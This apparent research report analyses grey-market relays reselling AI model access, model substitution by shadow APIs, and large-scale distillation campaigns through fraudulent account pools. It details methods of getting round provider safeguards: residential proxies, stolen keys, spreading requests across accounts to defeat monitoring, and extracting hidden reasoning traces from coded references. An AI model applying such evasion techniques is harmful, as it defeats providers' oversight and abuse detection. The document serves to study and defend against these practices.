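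Most of the software is free. In *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, a commentary on Lenhard's article, Willison (2026) points out that the two programs Lenhard found most often, one-api and new-api, are legitimate products for spreading requests across several keys. A company can use them to give each department a budget. Team Cymru mostly found a different program, sub2api, which ran on 9,456 of the first 10,867 servers. The two investigations probably looked for relays in different ways.

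Sub2api's GitHub page lists 26 commercial sponsors, which give a fair picture of the trade. Fifteen sell access to models through relays, and two sell accounts. Seven sell *residential proxies*, which route traffic through household internet connections so that it doesn't appear to come from a data centre. The other two are a delivery network for relay traffic and a reseller of image and video generation.

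Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 services and found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency, mainly stablecoins, which are designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. Payments from wallets that Chainalysis suspects are linked to China rose in the days after American companies released new models. Customers may have been rushing to try the models, but Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, acknowledges that its data cannot confirm the cause.

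### Why a ban leaves the market standing

Suppose Anthropic identifies a station and closes all 200 of its accounts. The operator loses the unused credit and buys another 200 accounts from the same merchants, who supply many other stations. If the operator gives up instead, the customers lose whatever they had paid in advance. They can find a competitor on a price-comparison site and switch to it by changing two settings on their computers. Qian writes that suppliers can help set up a replacement within hours.

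The servers are no easier to remove. Team Cymru found the first 10,867 on 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them. Outside companies may also decline to help. When the identity-management company Okta reported a reseller to Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, Cloudflare placed a phishing warning in front of the reseller's main site, but by 16 July 2026 it had declined to act against a second address the reseller used.

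The Chinese government could do more against resellers, since unregistered AI services are illegal in China and WeChat and Alipay payments leave records. Qian finds that the government is not especially motivated to stop developers from using American models, although an operator's risk grows with the size of the business.

Bans still cost resellers money, because they lose the credit left in each closed account. But a provider may have more control over its own prices than over the resellers. A blogger who writes as gogoduck912 divides resellers' customers into two groups. Some need a middleman because they cannot get a foreign card, and they will keep needing one. The others come for a low price, which resellers can offer only because the provider charges less for the same usage in one form than in another. If the provider closes that gap, the business of serving the second group collapses.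 However, closing it could mean cutting back free trials and generous subscriptions, which honest customers also like.

### How access can cost a tenth of the price or less

Lenhard found an offer of $3,333 of official Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. At about seven yuan to the dollar, that is $61, a discount of about 98%, so one dollar buys roughly $55 of usage. His article puts this at $0.13 of usage per dollar spent, but 0.13 is the price in yuan of one dollar's credit (425 / 3,333 ≈ 0.128).

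The offer is extreme but not unique. The ten cheapest stations on Lenhard's list had median discounts of 94.1% to 97.8%. Qian gives a more typical price of one yuan per dollar of usage at official rates, a discount of about 86%.

Free credit for new customers is the best-documented way to reach such prices. Okta examined a service called Poison Claude, which charges 5% to 15% of the official price. According to its website, the service buys cloud accounts that come with bonus credit and sends its customers' requests to Claude through them. In July 2026 Amazon gave new cloud customers $100 of credit that they could spend on AI models, and another $100 for completing certain tasks. Lenhard had seen the same abuse as an engineer at an AI gateway, where people opened accounts in bulk to collect free credit.

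A larger bonus lets a reseller spend more on each account. Qian says Anthropic's own free credit is $5. To supply the $3,333 offer, a reseller would need 667 accounts with $5 each, or 34 with $100 each. Since the customer pays only $61, the reseller could spend at most 9 cents on each $5 account but about $1.80 on each $100 account.

Start-up credit can be larger still. Google offers AI start-ups up to $350,000, and Anthropic offers $25,000 to $100,000. Ecomagent, the other service that Okta examined, claims to use such credit. A sample answer on its website carried an identifier typical of Google's cloud, but the answers to Okta's own test requests did not, so the claim is plausible but unconfirmed. Qian's list also includes education and corporate discounts, though the evidence for these is mostly what people in the trade say. Anthropic's tighter checks on educational and start-up accounts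 suggest that it had seen abuse of both.

Poison Claude and Ecomagent were both small. Each had left a status page open to the public, where Okta found that Poison Claude had 881 users, 872 of them active, and Ecomagent had fewer than 1,000. Okta thinks the Chinese-language services are much larger than these English-language ones, but the two examples show that a reseller can start without a big organization or many customers.

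Resellers can also exploit flat-rate subscriptions. A Claude Max plan costs $200 a month however much of its allowance the subscriber uses. A station can divide one plan among several customers and give each an hourly quota. According to gogoduck912, the plan is worth "thousands of dollars" at API prices. If the true figure were $3,000, the operator would pay less than 7 cents for each dollar of usage at API prices. Sub2api includes a component that turns subscriptions into API access, which is good evidence for the technique, but nobody has measured how much of the market depends on it.

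Theft can bring the operator's costs close to zero. Qian and Lenhard both report that stations use accounts paid for with stolen cards, and Lenhard also reports that some operators use up the service and then reverse the payment. Qian could not verify how large a share this is. The evidence for stolen credentials is firmer. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for them, and TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that criminals use stolen access to create proxy services.

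A reseller may not need an account. If a company's support chatbot answers questions on any topic, a reseller can pass customers' requests through it, and the company pays the bill. To see who looks for such openings, Lenhard's firm set up 14 decoy servers that seemed to offer free use of a model. In four weeks they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 network addresses, according to *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026). Only about 6% of the addresses sent requests for a model to generate anything. Most of the requests checked what was available, and the data don't show which visitors worked for resellers.

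Lenhard's account of the market also calls for some caution. Willison notes that its main source was a single thread on a Chinese forum, and Qian relied partly on informal conversations. The operators' claims about each other's methods are not easy to check, unlike the prices, which the stations publish.

### What the customer receives

A station can also save money by delivering less than it sold. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, tested for this in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They call these services *shadow APIs*. To find some, they searched the code published with papers from two large AI conferences, then looked for other projects that used the same addresses. They identified 17 services in 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the services.

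The researchers tested eight models at each of three popular services, for a total of 24 endpoints. They sent each endpoint questions chosen to bring out differences between models, then used a program called LLMmap to find the known model with the most similar answers. For 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was not the model on sale. For example, GPT-4o-mini from one service most resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download.

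A failed fingerprint is good evidence that an endpoint differs from the official service, but it does not identify the model that answered, because LLMmap can only choose among models it has fingerprints for. The endpoints that two of the services offered as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, another small open model, yet they scored only about 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics test. A model that small should have done far worse, so something else was probably answering.

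A failed fingerprint does not prove that the operator was cheating to save money. Two services that sold Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to deliver the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, and one that sold GPT-4o-mini seemed to deliver the larger GPT-4o. A supplier further up the chain could have made the switch without telling the station. Chance is a less likely explanation for the overall result, because LLMmap wrongly flagged only 3% of honest servers when Zhang and colleagues tried it on servers whose models they knew. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce less than one false flag on average.

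Passing the fingerprint test also proves little. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint at all three services, but its accuracy on questions from the American medical licensing exam was 83.82% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off or cut short, which would make each answer cheaper. The resellers' almost identical scores would also fit a shared supplier, but the researchers could not establish the cause.

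These services closed or changed quickly. The measurements date from late 2025, and four of the 17 had shut down by the time the researchers wrote up their work. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays selling the newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They asked factual questions that the real model answers correctly and cheaper ones tend to miss. Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price gave results noticeably different from the real model's, as did two of the ten that charged the same or more.

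With so few relays, this gap could be chance (p = 0.07), so it is only weak evidence that a low price is a warning sign. Zhang and colleagues had found no relation between an endpoint's price and its loss of accuracy. When Wu and colleagues retested 35 relay-model combinations 11 to 18 days later, seven had gained or lost a flag. They chose relays with English websites that took credit cards or PayPal, so their figures may not hold for the stations that most Chinese customers use.

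Relays can also bill customers for extra tokens. Providers charge by the *token*, a short piece of text, and the customer has to trust the relay's count. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. At one of them, Wu and colleagues confirmed from their account balance that they had paid for the extra tokens. The relay might have added hidden instructions to each request or simply reported a false number. If a relay charges a tenth of the official price per token but bills for ten times as many tokens, the customer pays as much as they would for the official API.

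Some of the extra cost may be accidental. A provider charges much less to reprocess text that the same account sent a moment ago, which matters for programming tools because they resend the whole conversation at every step. If the station moves a customer to another account partway through a job, the discount no longer applies to the text already sent.

### The sale of logged conversations

The station's server handles every question and answer in readable form, so its operator can keep copies. A long programming session is valuable training material because it contains a real problem, the model's attempts and signs of which attempt worked. Qian reports that several Chinese developers claim the cheap access is only a way to attract customers and the profit comes from selling their conversations, but adds that nobody has verified whether operators sell logs systematically, or to whom.

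The indirect evidence is weak. Collections of Claude's answers with no clear source circulate on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. They could have come from a station, but anyone with an ordinary account could also have made them. On the forum that Lenhard read, an anonymous user called distillation a business worth billions of yuan but declined to name any companies. A relay can return perfect answers and still store everything, so tests like those of Wu and colleagues cannot detect this storage.

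A low price is not evidence that a station sells conversations, although Qian argues that prices of 5% or 10% of the official rate only make sense if the operator earns money from the logs. Poison Claude advertised prices in that range and attributed them to bonus credit, and stolen accounts or substituted models could explain even lower ones. Customers still have good reason to worry, since nothing prevents a station from selling their conversations, and the code, passwords or business plans in them could be worth more to a blackmailer than to an AI company.

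### Routers that work in the open

Technically, OpenRouter and Vercel's gateway do much the same thing as a transfer station. Zhang and colleagues excluded such routing services from their audit if the services disclosed where they sent requests. They define a shadow API as one that sells access on the intermediary's own credentials, doesn't document its suppliers and serves regions that the provider excludes. A documented channel is run by a registered company that publishes its terms and issues proper invoices.

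For a provider, the important difference between a disclosed router and an unauthorised station is that the provider has a contract with the router and can ask it to remove a customer or pass along a safety identifier. Price and quality don't distinguish the two, since a disclosed router can be slow or badly run and an unauthorised station may deliver the real model for months. OpenAI's new approval rule makes the distinction clearer, at least for its own models. Many sellers currently fall somewhere in between, with a polished website, public prices and no explanation of where their access comes from.

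### What the provider can no longer see

A station might have 40 accounts and 1,000 customers. One customer might ask twelve questions that look harmless separately but together describe an attack on a hospital's network. If the station picks an account at random for each question, the twelve end up in about ten accounts, mixed with other customers' requests. To Anthropic, each account looks like one user even though many customers share it, and this customer's questions look like they came from about ten users. If Anthropic bans the account that sent the worst question, the customer continues with the other 39.

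When a request sent through a proxy really reaches Claude, Anthropic still runs the model and its classifiers still check the text, so a question they block for an ordinary customer is also blocked for the proxy's users. Qian writes that the proxy's operator, not the provider, controls *inference* (the running of the model) for these users, which overstates the operator's control over such requests. Proxies do weaken safeguards that depend on knowing who is asking, such as tracking how someone's questions develop over weeks or keeping a banned person out.

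Token pricing slightly helps the provider here, because an operator who wants the discount on repeated text has a reason to keep each customer on the same account for the length of a job. Anthropic would then see at least that whole job, though not what the customer did the week before. An operator who spends other people's credit may not care about the discount.

Providers can also search for patterns across accounts. Anthropic's Clio system, which groups similar conversations, once helped the company find a network of accounts using nearly identical prompts to produce spam. Someone who varies the wording and spreads a task over many accounts is much harder to find this way. According to *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, proxy services mix traffic across cloud platforms as well as accounts.

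The stations may be easier to recognise than their customers. Team Cymru has given the affected providers the addresses of the relays it found, and Anthropic told WIRED that it works to detect and disrupt proxy networks. An account that handles dozens of unrelated projects around the clock also stands out, although the homework company's account might look similar. Residential proxies make stations harder to detect by giving one station's accounts many different home IP addresses.

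Even when investigators find a relay, they may not learn what people use it for. Team Cymru watched 17 relays send about 81 gigabytes to Anthropic's API and receive 1.4 gigabytes. It considered this consistent with large-scale automated querying, possibly for distillation, but could not read the requests. Ordinary programming tools could produce the same imbalance, since they send whole files and long conversations and often get back only a few changed lines.

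Sub2api keeps separate user accounts, bills each user and can audit prompts, so a reseller running it can connect a request to a paying customer. Anthropic has no contract that would let it ask for those records. They may not include the customer's name anyway, because many resellers require no personal information and some customers pay in cryptocurrency.

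## Harvesting model outputs through thousands of accounts

AI companies that want to train their models on Claude's answers often use the same kind of account pool as the programmer in Chengdu. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this on an industrial scale. Its announcement is the source of the figures in the first section: over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

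MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. All three targeted Claude's strongest skills, such as programming and using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude mark answers against a grading scheme, because a model in training can learn from the marks.

Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax's accounts probably didn't need new approval to use the model, so Anthropic had no extra chance to check who was behind them.

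Anthropic also described a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed harvesting requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic did not name the company that used this network or say how many of the network's accounts were among the 24,000.

### What the average hides

The 24,000 accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. A programming tool sends a new request each time the model reads a file or runs a test, so an honest developer could reach that number within days. If Anthropic banned every account that passed 670 exchanges, it would lose many of its best customers.

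The average also combines very different accounts. Moonshot used only "hundreds" of accounts. If it used 500, they averaged about 6,800 exchanges each, and the remaining 23,500 accounts averaged about 560. The average also doesn't show whether an account sent 670 requests in an afternoon or over six months, two patterns that look quite different.

Anthropic's later disclosures give dates for several campaigns, so daily rates can be calculated. Anthropic attributed the largest to Alibaba. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic accused the company of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba.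 The two periods overlap, so the totals cannot be added.

The same report covers campaigns by other Chinese companies, including the phone maker Xiaomi and Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai. The last column of this table divides the exchanges by the accounts and the days:

| Campaign | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, forwarding its customers' requests | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |
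| Xiaomi | 20 days, March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Alibaba, June letter | 45 days, April to June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | About 26 |
| Zhipu, collecting Claude's reasoning | 10 days, June | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Alibaba at its peak | One day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 850 |

An account that sends 6 or 26 requests a day is less active than many honest programmers' accounts. One that sends 850 a day should stand out among individuals but could pass for a small business with an app. These figures are averages, and Zhipu's rate assumes that its 273 accounts carried all the traffic in that row. Still, they show that a harvester can use either many low-volume accounts or fewer high-volume ones, so no single limit on volume works well against both.

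### What happened after the bans

One of Alibaba's two main account pools had nearly 5,000 accounts, which used residential proxies, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second pool.

The public accusation in June does not seem to have stopped the campaign either. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the letter fell within the May-to-July period, 122 million remain. Spread over the 56 days after 5 June, that is about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the letter. Either Alibaba more than tripled its rate after the letter's cut-off date, or Anthropic later found earlier traffic it had missed.

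Because bans were not enough, Anthropic also tried to make each answer less useful for training. Harvesters especially want *reasoning traces*, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer, because another model can learn the method from them. Anthropic hides the full trace and returns a coded reference to it. The customer's software sends this reference back in later requests so that Claude can continue its work. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, started new conversations and got Claude to turn them back into full traces.

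With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing the part of a conversation that comes before Claude's reasoning, a common step in such tricks. This defence helps even if Anthropic never discovers that 3,500 accounts belong to one company. The restriction may also make older accounts more valuable to harvesters, since Anthropic mentions it only for new ones.

### Harvesting without opening accounts

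A company can also train on Claude's answers without sending Claude any requests. Anthropic reports that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from apps and routing services that people used to reach Claude. SenseTime would not have needed an Anthropic account for this, so an identity check could not have stopped it.

According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company with no obvious connection to it. The service offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax ran the service to collect training data. If so, its paying customers were also supplying it with realistic questions.

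In a similar scheme, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. One user uploaded surveillance records about a person in Chengdu to what they believed was Moonshot's Kimi model, but the records went to an American company. Anthropic thinks this user was probably linked to the Chinese military.

These arrangements make harvesting hard to separate from ordinary use. Uren (2026) argues in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that ordinary customers help finance the gray market and that the logs used for distillation are a by-product. He therefore expects the market to survive most measures against the laboratories, though he considers penalties on particular companies more promising.

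### How Anthropic connected accounts to companies

Linking two accounts to the same pool is easier than identifying who is using the pool. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests with coordinated timing, which suggested that software was dividing the work among them. But resellers use the same kind of software to serve ordinary customers, so this pattern alone is not enough to identify the user as an AI laboratory.

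To identify who was behind the accounts, Anthropic relied mainly on *metadata*, the information that accompanies a request apart from its text. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. In MiniMax's case, the timing of the activity also matched the company's published product plans. Some of Anthropic's industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions.

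Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic has published an approximation of one prompt, but not the logs or the metadata that identified the researchers. Its September report lists domains and a server address for a dating-app fraud, so that other companies can look for them, but nothing comparable for the distillation campaigns. Publishing such details could help harvesters hide, though it would also let others test the accusations. Anthropic also has a commercial and political interest in the matter, since it competes with these companies and used the February announcement to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China.

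The accused companies have said almost nothing in public. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three had responded in February. Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). An expert quoted in that article, former SenseTime research institute head Tian Feng, attributed the accusations to "technological hegemony anxiety" and said that distillation is a common technique. Distillation is common, but Anthropic's complaint is about the fake accounts and the lack of permission.

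A better objection is that Anthropic may have counted some ordinary resale traffic as harvesting. A pool of accounts can serve a laboratory and thousands of programmers at the same time, and some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. To get the totals right, Anthropic would have to attribute individual requests, not whole accounts, to each company. It can sometimes do this. In one biology case, it recognised that a single account relayed requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers, and identified which exchanges belonged to one grant application.

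The evidence that Alibaba harvested outputs is fairly specific. Its system added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning between text markers, ready for use as training data. An ordinary programmer would have little reason to do that. But Anthropic also reports that Alibaba used Claude to build its internal software, and does not state whether the 151 million exchanges include that work.

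The figures for Moonshot are harder to interpret because Moonshot was also using Claude to answer its own customers. Anthropic attributes over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot and describes all of them as distillation, but it found only that Moonshot had saved "at least a portion" of the customer exchanges. The totals are therefore better evidence of how much traffic a company sent through fake accounts than of how much training data it obtained. They could also be too low, since they leave out anything Anthropic missed and may leave out requests through clouds whose logs it cannot see.

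### OpenAI, Google and the US government

Other American companies have reported similar campaigns. OpenAI told a U.S. House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers, according to Just Security. Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning but did not name the actor, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

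To show how much the harvested text could matter, CNAS also cites an estimate by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS argues that even a third of that would far exceed the 6.4 billion tokens that the research group Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used to fine-tune its R1 model on worked examples.

But the three companies took unequal shares. DeepSeek made less than 1% of the exchanges. Assuming the same length per exchange, that comes to between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens, less than the R1 set. The comparison fits MiniMax much better. Nobody outside these companies can measure how much the answers improved their models. As CNAS explains, that would require training the same model twice, with and without the harvested data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

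On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory on harvesting model outputs. According to WaterISAC (2026), which circulates security warnings to water utilities, the advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai and dates the campaigns to at least late 2024. The agencies accuse the six companies of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, as quoted by Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026).

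The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies think the companies got access by opening fraudulent accounts, using single accounts from many network addresses, and sending requests through transfer stations, clouds and routing services that removed identifying information. If a provider blocked one route, the companies' software automatically switched to another. The advisory describes distillation as the core of how these companies develop models. It concludes that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is a much weaker claim than saying it directed them.

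The advisory makes the accusations more credible, but it may not be independent confirmation. Anthropic had been sharing technical evidence with the authorities since February, and five of the six companies also appear in its own disclosures. The sixth, StepFun, does not, which suggests the agencies also had other sources. None of the six answered The Next Web's requests for comment. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

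The agencies recommend that providers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, without telling them. This could spoil the harvested data without prompting the operator to switch accounts. But a customer whom the provider wrongly suspected would also get worse answers and might never find out why, whereas a banned customer would at least know to appeal.

### Discounts and trust programmes as entry points

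In February Anthropic said that people most often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up programmes to create fraudulent accounts. Providers created these routes to help customers they particularly want, so the routes can offer free credit or looser safeguards, which attract harvesters. Members of a security programme also have a plausible reason to send thousands of strange, automated requests.

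A provider that offers such benefits therefore needs stronger evidence from applicants than from ordinary customers. Anthropic's tighter checks on these routes probably make the most rewarding accounts harder to get, but a harvester can use ordinary ones instead. Many of Alibaba's accounts used disposable email addresses, which would make it hard to pose as a university or an established company.

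By September, Anthropic could also require an identity check when it saw signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it banned accounts that failed. This limits checks to suspicious accounts instead of requiring a passport from every customer. It works less well when a proxy service uses an API key stolen from a real company, because the company's own staff could pass the check. Anthropic also looks for usage patterns that suggest harvesting, a method that does not depend on who opened the account.

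Restricting the model itself seems to have worked better so far. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which were not available to the public. Zhipu tried to harvest the cybersecurity skills of Fable, a public model, but gave up when the safeguards spoiled its results. Its employees switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

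## What extra identities cost and when they stop paying

A harvester will give up if its accounts cost more than the answers are worth. Identity checks help against harvesters mainly by raising that cost. The increase depends on the price of a false, borrowed or hired identity and on how many answers the harvester gets from each one.

### Douceur's theorem

Douceur wrote in 2002 about peer-to-peer systems, in which many people's computers share a job such as storing files. Such a system might keep copies of a file on five computers so that no single hostile machine can destroy it, but this protection fails if one machine is posing as all five.

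He assumed conditions that favour the defender, in which every message arrives, the cryptography holds, and nobody can take over an existing participant's identity. Each honest participant presents one identity, while a dishonest one presents as many as it can. Without a central authority, a computer has to test newcomers itself or trust other participants to vouch for them.

A computer can test newcomers by giving each one a task that is meant to be too much for one machine to do for several identities at once, such as solving a hard puzzle within a minute. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest machine, so an attacker with 50 times that machine's computing power can solve 50 puzzles in the minute and pass as 50 participants. If newcomers take the test at different times, the attacker can create any number of identities by reusing the same machine for each one.

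Vouching doesn't help much. If a newcomer needs ten accepted identities to vouch for it, an attacker who already has ten can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker with only the weakest machine can end up with 100 identities if 1,000 honest participants run their tests at different times, because the attacker can present a different identity to each group of ten.

Douceur concluded that one party can always present many identities unless three conditions hold together. Everyone must have nearly the same resources, all participants must test all newcomers at the same moment, and newcomers must need more participants to vouch for them than there are dishonest participants. He thought these conditions unrealistic for any large system.

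The theorem does not apply to an API provider, because it can be the central authority that Douceur's computers lack. It can demand a government document and keep a record of who has already shown one. The record matters as much as the document, because without it one person can pass the same face check for several accounts, and the provider is no better off than a computer that tests newcomers one at a time.

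The provider still depends on whoever issues and checks the documents. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, Douceur proved that only trusted certification could eliminate the attack completely. The survey adds that the certifying authority must give each party exactly one identity. Governments don't do this, since they issue passports, driver's licences and residence permits to the same person, and some people are citizens of two countries. A corrupt clerk can also sell a genuine passport in a false name, which Persona's software would probably accept.

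Douceur also warned about relying on a certifier that never agreed to be one. A storage system called CFS identified computers partly by their network addresses, so it depended on those addresses being scarce. Designers with no connection to CFS then proposed a privacy feature for the next generation of addresses that would have removed much of that scarcity. A provider that checks phone numbers takes a similar risk, because phone companies have no duty to keep numbers scarce for the provider.

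### The harvester's bill

Suppose a harvester wants *Q* answers. Each account yields *y* answers before the provider bans it or its credit runs out, and needs a new identity that costs *c*. The harvester needs *N* = *Q* / *y* identities, which cost *cQ* / *y* in total. Identities therefore add *c* / *y* to the cost of each answer, on top of any fees for using the model.

Anthropic's February figures give *Q* = 16 million and *y* = 667. If an identity costs an illustrative $30, the harvester needs about 24,000 of them, and they add 4.5 cents to the cost of each request. The table also shows what happens if the provider cuts the yield to a tenth, if the price of an identity rises tenfold, and if both happen:

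| | Identities | Total cost | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| *y* = 667, *c* = $30 | 24,000 | $720,000 | 4.5 cents |
| One tenth of the yield | 240,000 | $7.2 million | 45 cents |
| Ten times the price | 24,000 | $7.2 million | 45 cents |
| Both | 240,000 | $72 million | $4.50 |

The true yield may be higher than 667, because Anthropic stopped counting when it caught the accounts or published its figures, and some accounts might have had many more requests answered. The harvesters may also have opened several accounts with one identity. With *k* accounts per identity, the cost per request falls to *c* / (*ky*).

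Nathan Lambert's estimate of 150 to 400 billion tokens for the same 16 million exchanges is roughly 9,400 to 25,000 tokens each. At an illustrative $5 per million tokens, the model's usage fees would be 4.7 to 12.5 cents per exchange. Identities at $30 each would at most roughly double that bill, which a company that trains frontier models could easily afford. At $4.50 a request, it would have to choose its requests more carefully.

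Identity costs deter a small harvest much less. Collecting the 3,000 question-and-answer pairs that improved a very small model at school mathematics would take five accounts in the base case, with identities costing $150 in total. Even in the last row of the table, it would take 45 identities, costing $13,500 in total.

### Why a reseller stops before a harvester

Free credit can pay for the identity. Call the value of the credit to the operator *b*, the value of each answer *v* and the fee for each request *p*. An extra identity is worth buying as long as

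*c* < *b* + *y*(*v* − *p*).

For a reseller that relies on free credit, only *b* matters, and *b* is much less than the credit's face value. Poison Claude, a service Okta examined, charges 5% to 15% of the official price, so $100 of bonus credit brings in only $5 to $15 of revenue. If each account needed a $30 identity, the service would lose money on every account. To break even, it would have to charge at least 30% of the official price. Customers who only wanted a bargain might then leave, but those who cannot buy from Anthropic would probably stay.

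A harvester keeps the answers, so *v* matters more to it. The most it will pay depends on its other options for getting training data, such as generating it with an openly published model, hiring programmers to write examples, or buying transcripts as SenseTime did. Once the cost of identities makes direct harvesting more expensive than buying transcripts, the harvester can switch, and the provider may see the fake accounts disappear while still losing as much of the model's output.

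### When willing people run out

So far, a lower yield and a higher price have had the same effect on the total cost. Their effects differ once the price of an identity rises with the number the harvester buys. The price can rise because a recruiter will start with the people who are easiest to persuade, and later recruits may want more money or live further away.

Suppose the price of an identity starts at $30 and rises by $2.50 for every thousand people recruited. The last of 24,000 identities then costs $90, the average is $60, and the total is $1.44 million, or 9 cents a request. If the provider cuts the yield per identity to a tenth, the harvester has to recruit 240,000 people. The last one costs $630 and the total is $79.2 million, or $4.95 a request. If the starting price instead rises tenfold to $300, with the same increase per thousand, the total is $7.92 million. Under these assumptions,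 cutting the yield to a tenth costs the harvester ten times as much as raising the starting price tenfold.

Nobody has measured this curve for AI accounts. The nearest evidence is the price of text-message verifications, which sellers provide to people who want fake accounts. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that these prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp in the 30 days before 61 national elections, when demand for local accounts apparently rises. The price of hired people may rise more steeply, because a recruiter can't add people as easily as a seller can buy more SIM cards. Forgery probably limits that rise, because an operator will switch to forged documents once they are cheaper.

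### When one ban exposes the others

A ban costs the harvester more if it helps the provider find other accounts. Suppose an operator keeps *m* accounts running and replaces each one it loses. When Anthropic bans an account, it looks for others that share its payment card, network address or habits, and it finds any given account in the pool with probability *r*. If every request carries the same small risk of detection, the average yield falls from *y* to

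*y* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

With 200 accounts and only a 5% chance of tracing each of the others from any one account, the yield per account drops from 667 requests to about 61. At $30 an identity, the cost per request rises from 4.5 cents to 49 cents. If Anthropic could trace every account from any one of them, all 200 together would get only about as many requests answered as a single isolated account.

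The operator can lower *r* by giving each account its own card, email address and home internet connection, but these cost money and so raise *c*. It can also split the accounts into separate pools, which limits the damage from any one discovery. Alibaba had a second pool ready when Anthropic closed the first, which suggests it had planned for such losses.

Honest customers may also share a network address, like students in a dormitory, or a payment card, like ten employees at a small company. If Anthropic wrongly bans one of them, aggressive account linking could get the rest banned too.

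### What phone numbers cost

A phone number is the cheapest of these identities. In the year to July 2025, a text-message verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but only $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. The University of Cambridge attributes the high prices to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial".

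At the American price, phone numbers for 24,000 accounts would cost $6,240, or about 0.04 cents a request. Even Japanese numbers would add less than a cent a request. The index covers more than 500 social media and commercial platforms. An account with an AI provider might cost more, but it would have to cost far more to deter a harvester.

Differences between countries matter less than they seem to, because a harvester can choose the cheapest country that the provider accepts. Japan's rules protect a provider only if it rejects phone numbers from countries with laxer rules. Those include the United States, so an American company would have to reject numbers from its own country.

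Sellers also don't always deliver working numbers. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If both vendors charged 26 cents for every attempt, a working number would cost $1.24 from the first and 29 cents from the second. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Platforms can often recognise virtual numbers that companies buy in bulk, but a physical SIM card from an ordinary phone company looks like any other customer's. One card can also verify accounts on hundreds of platforms.

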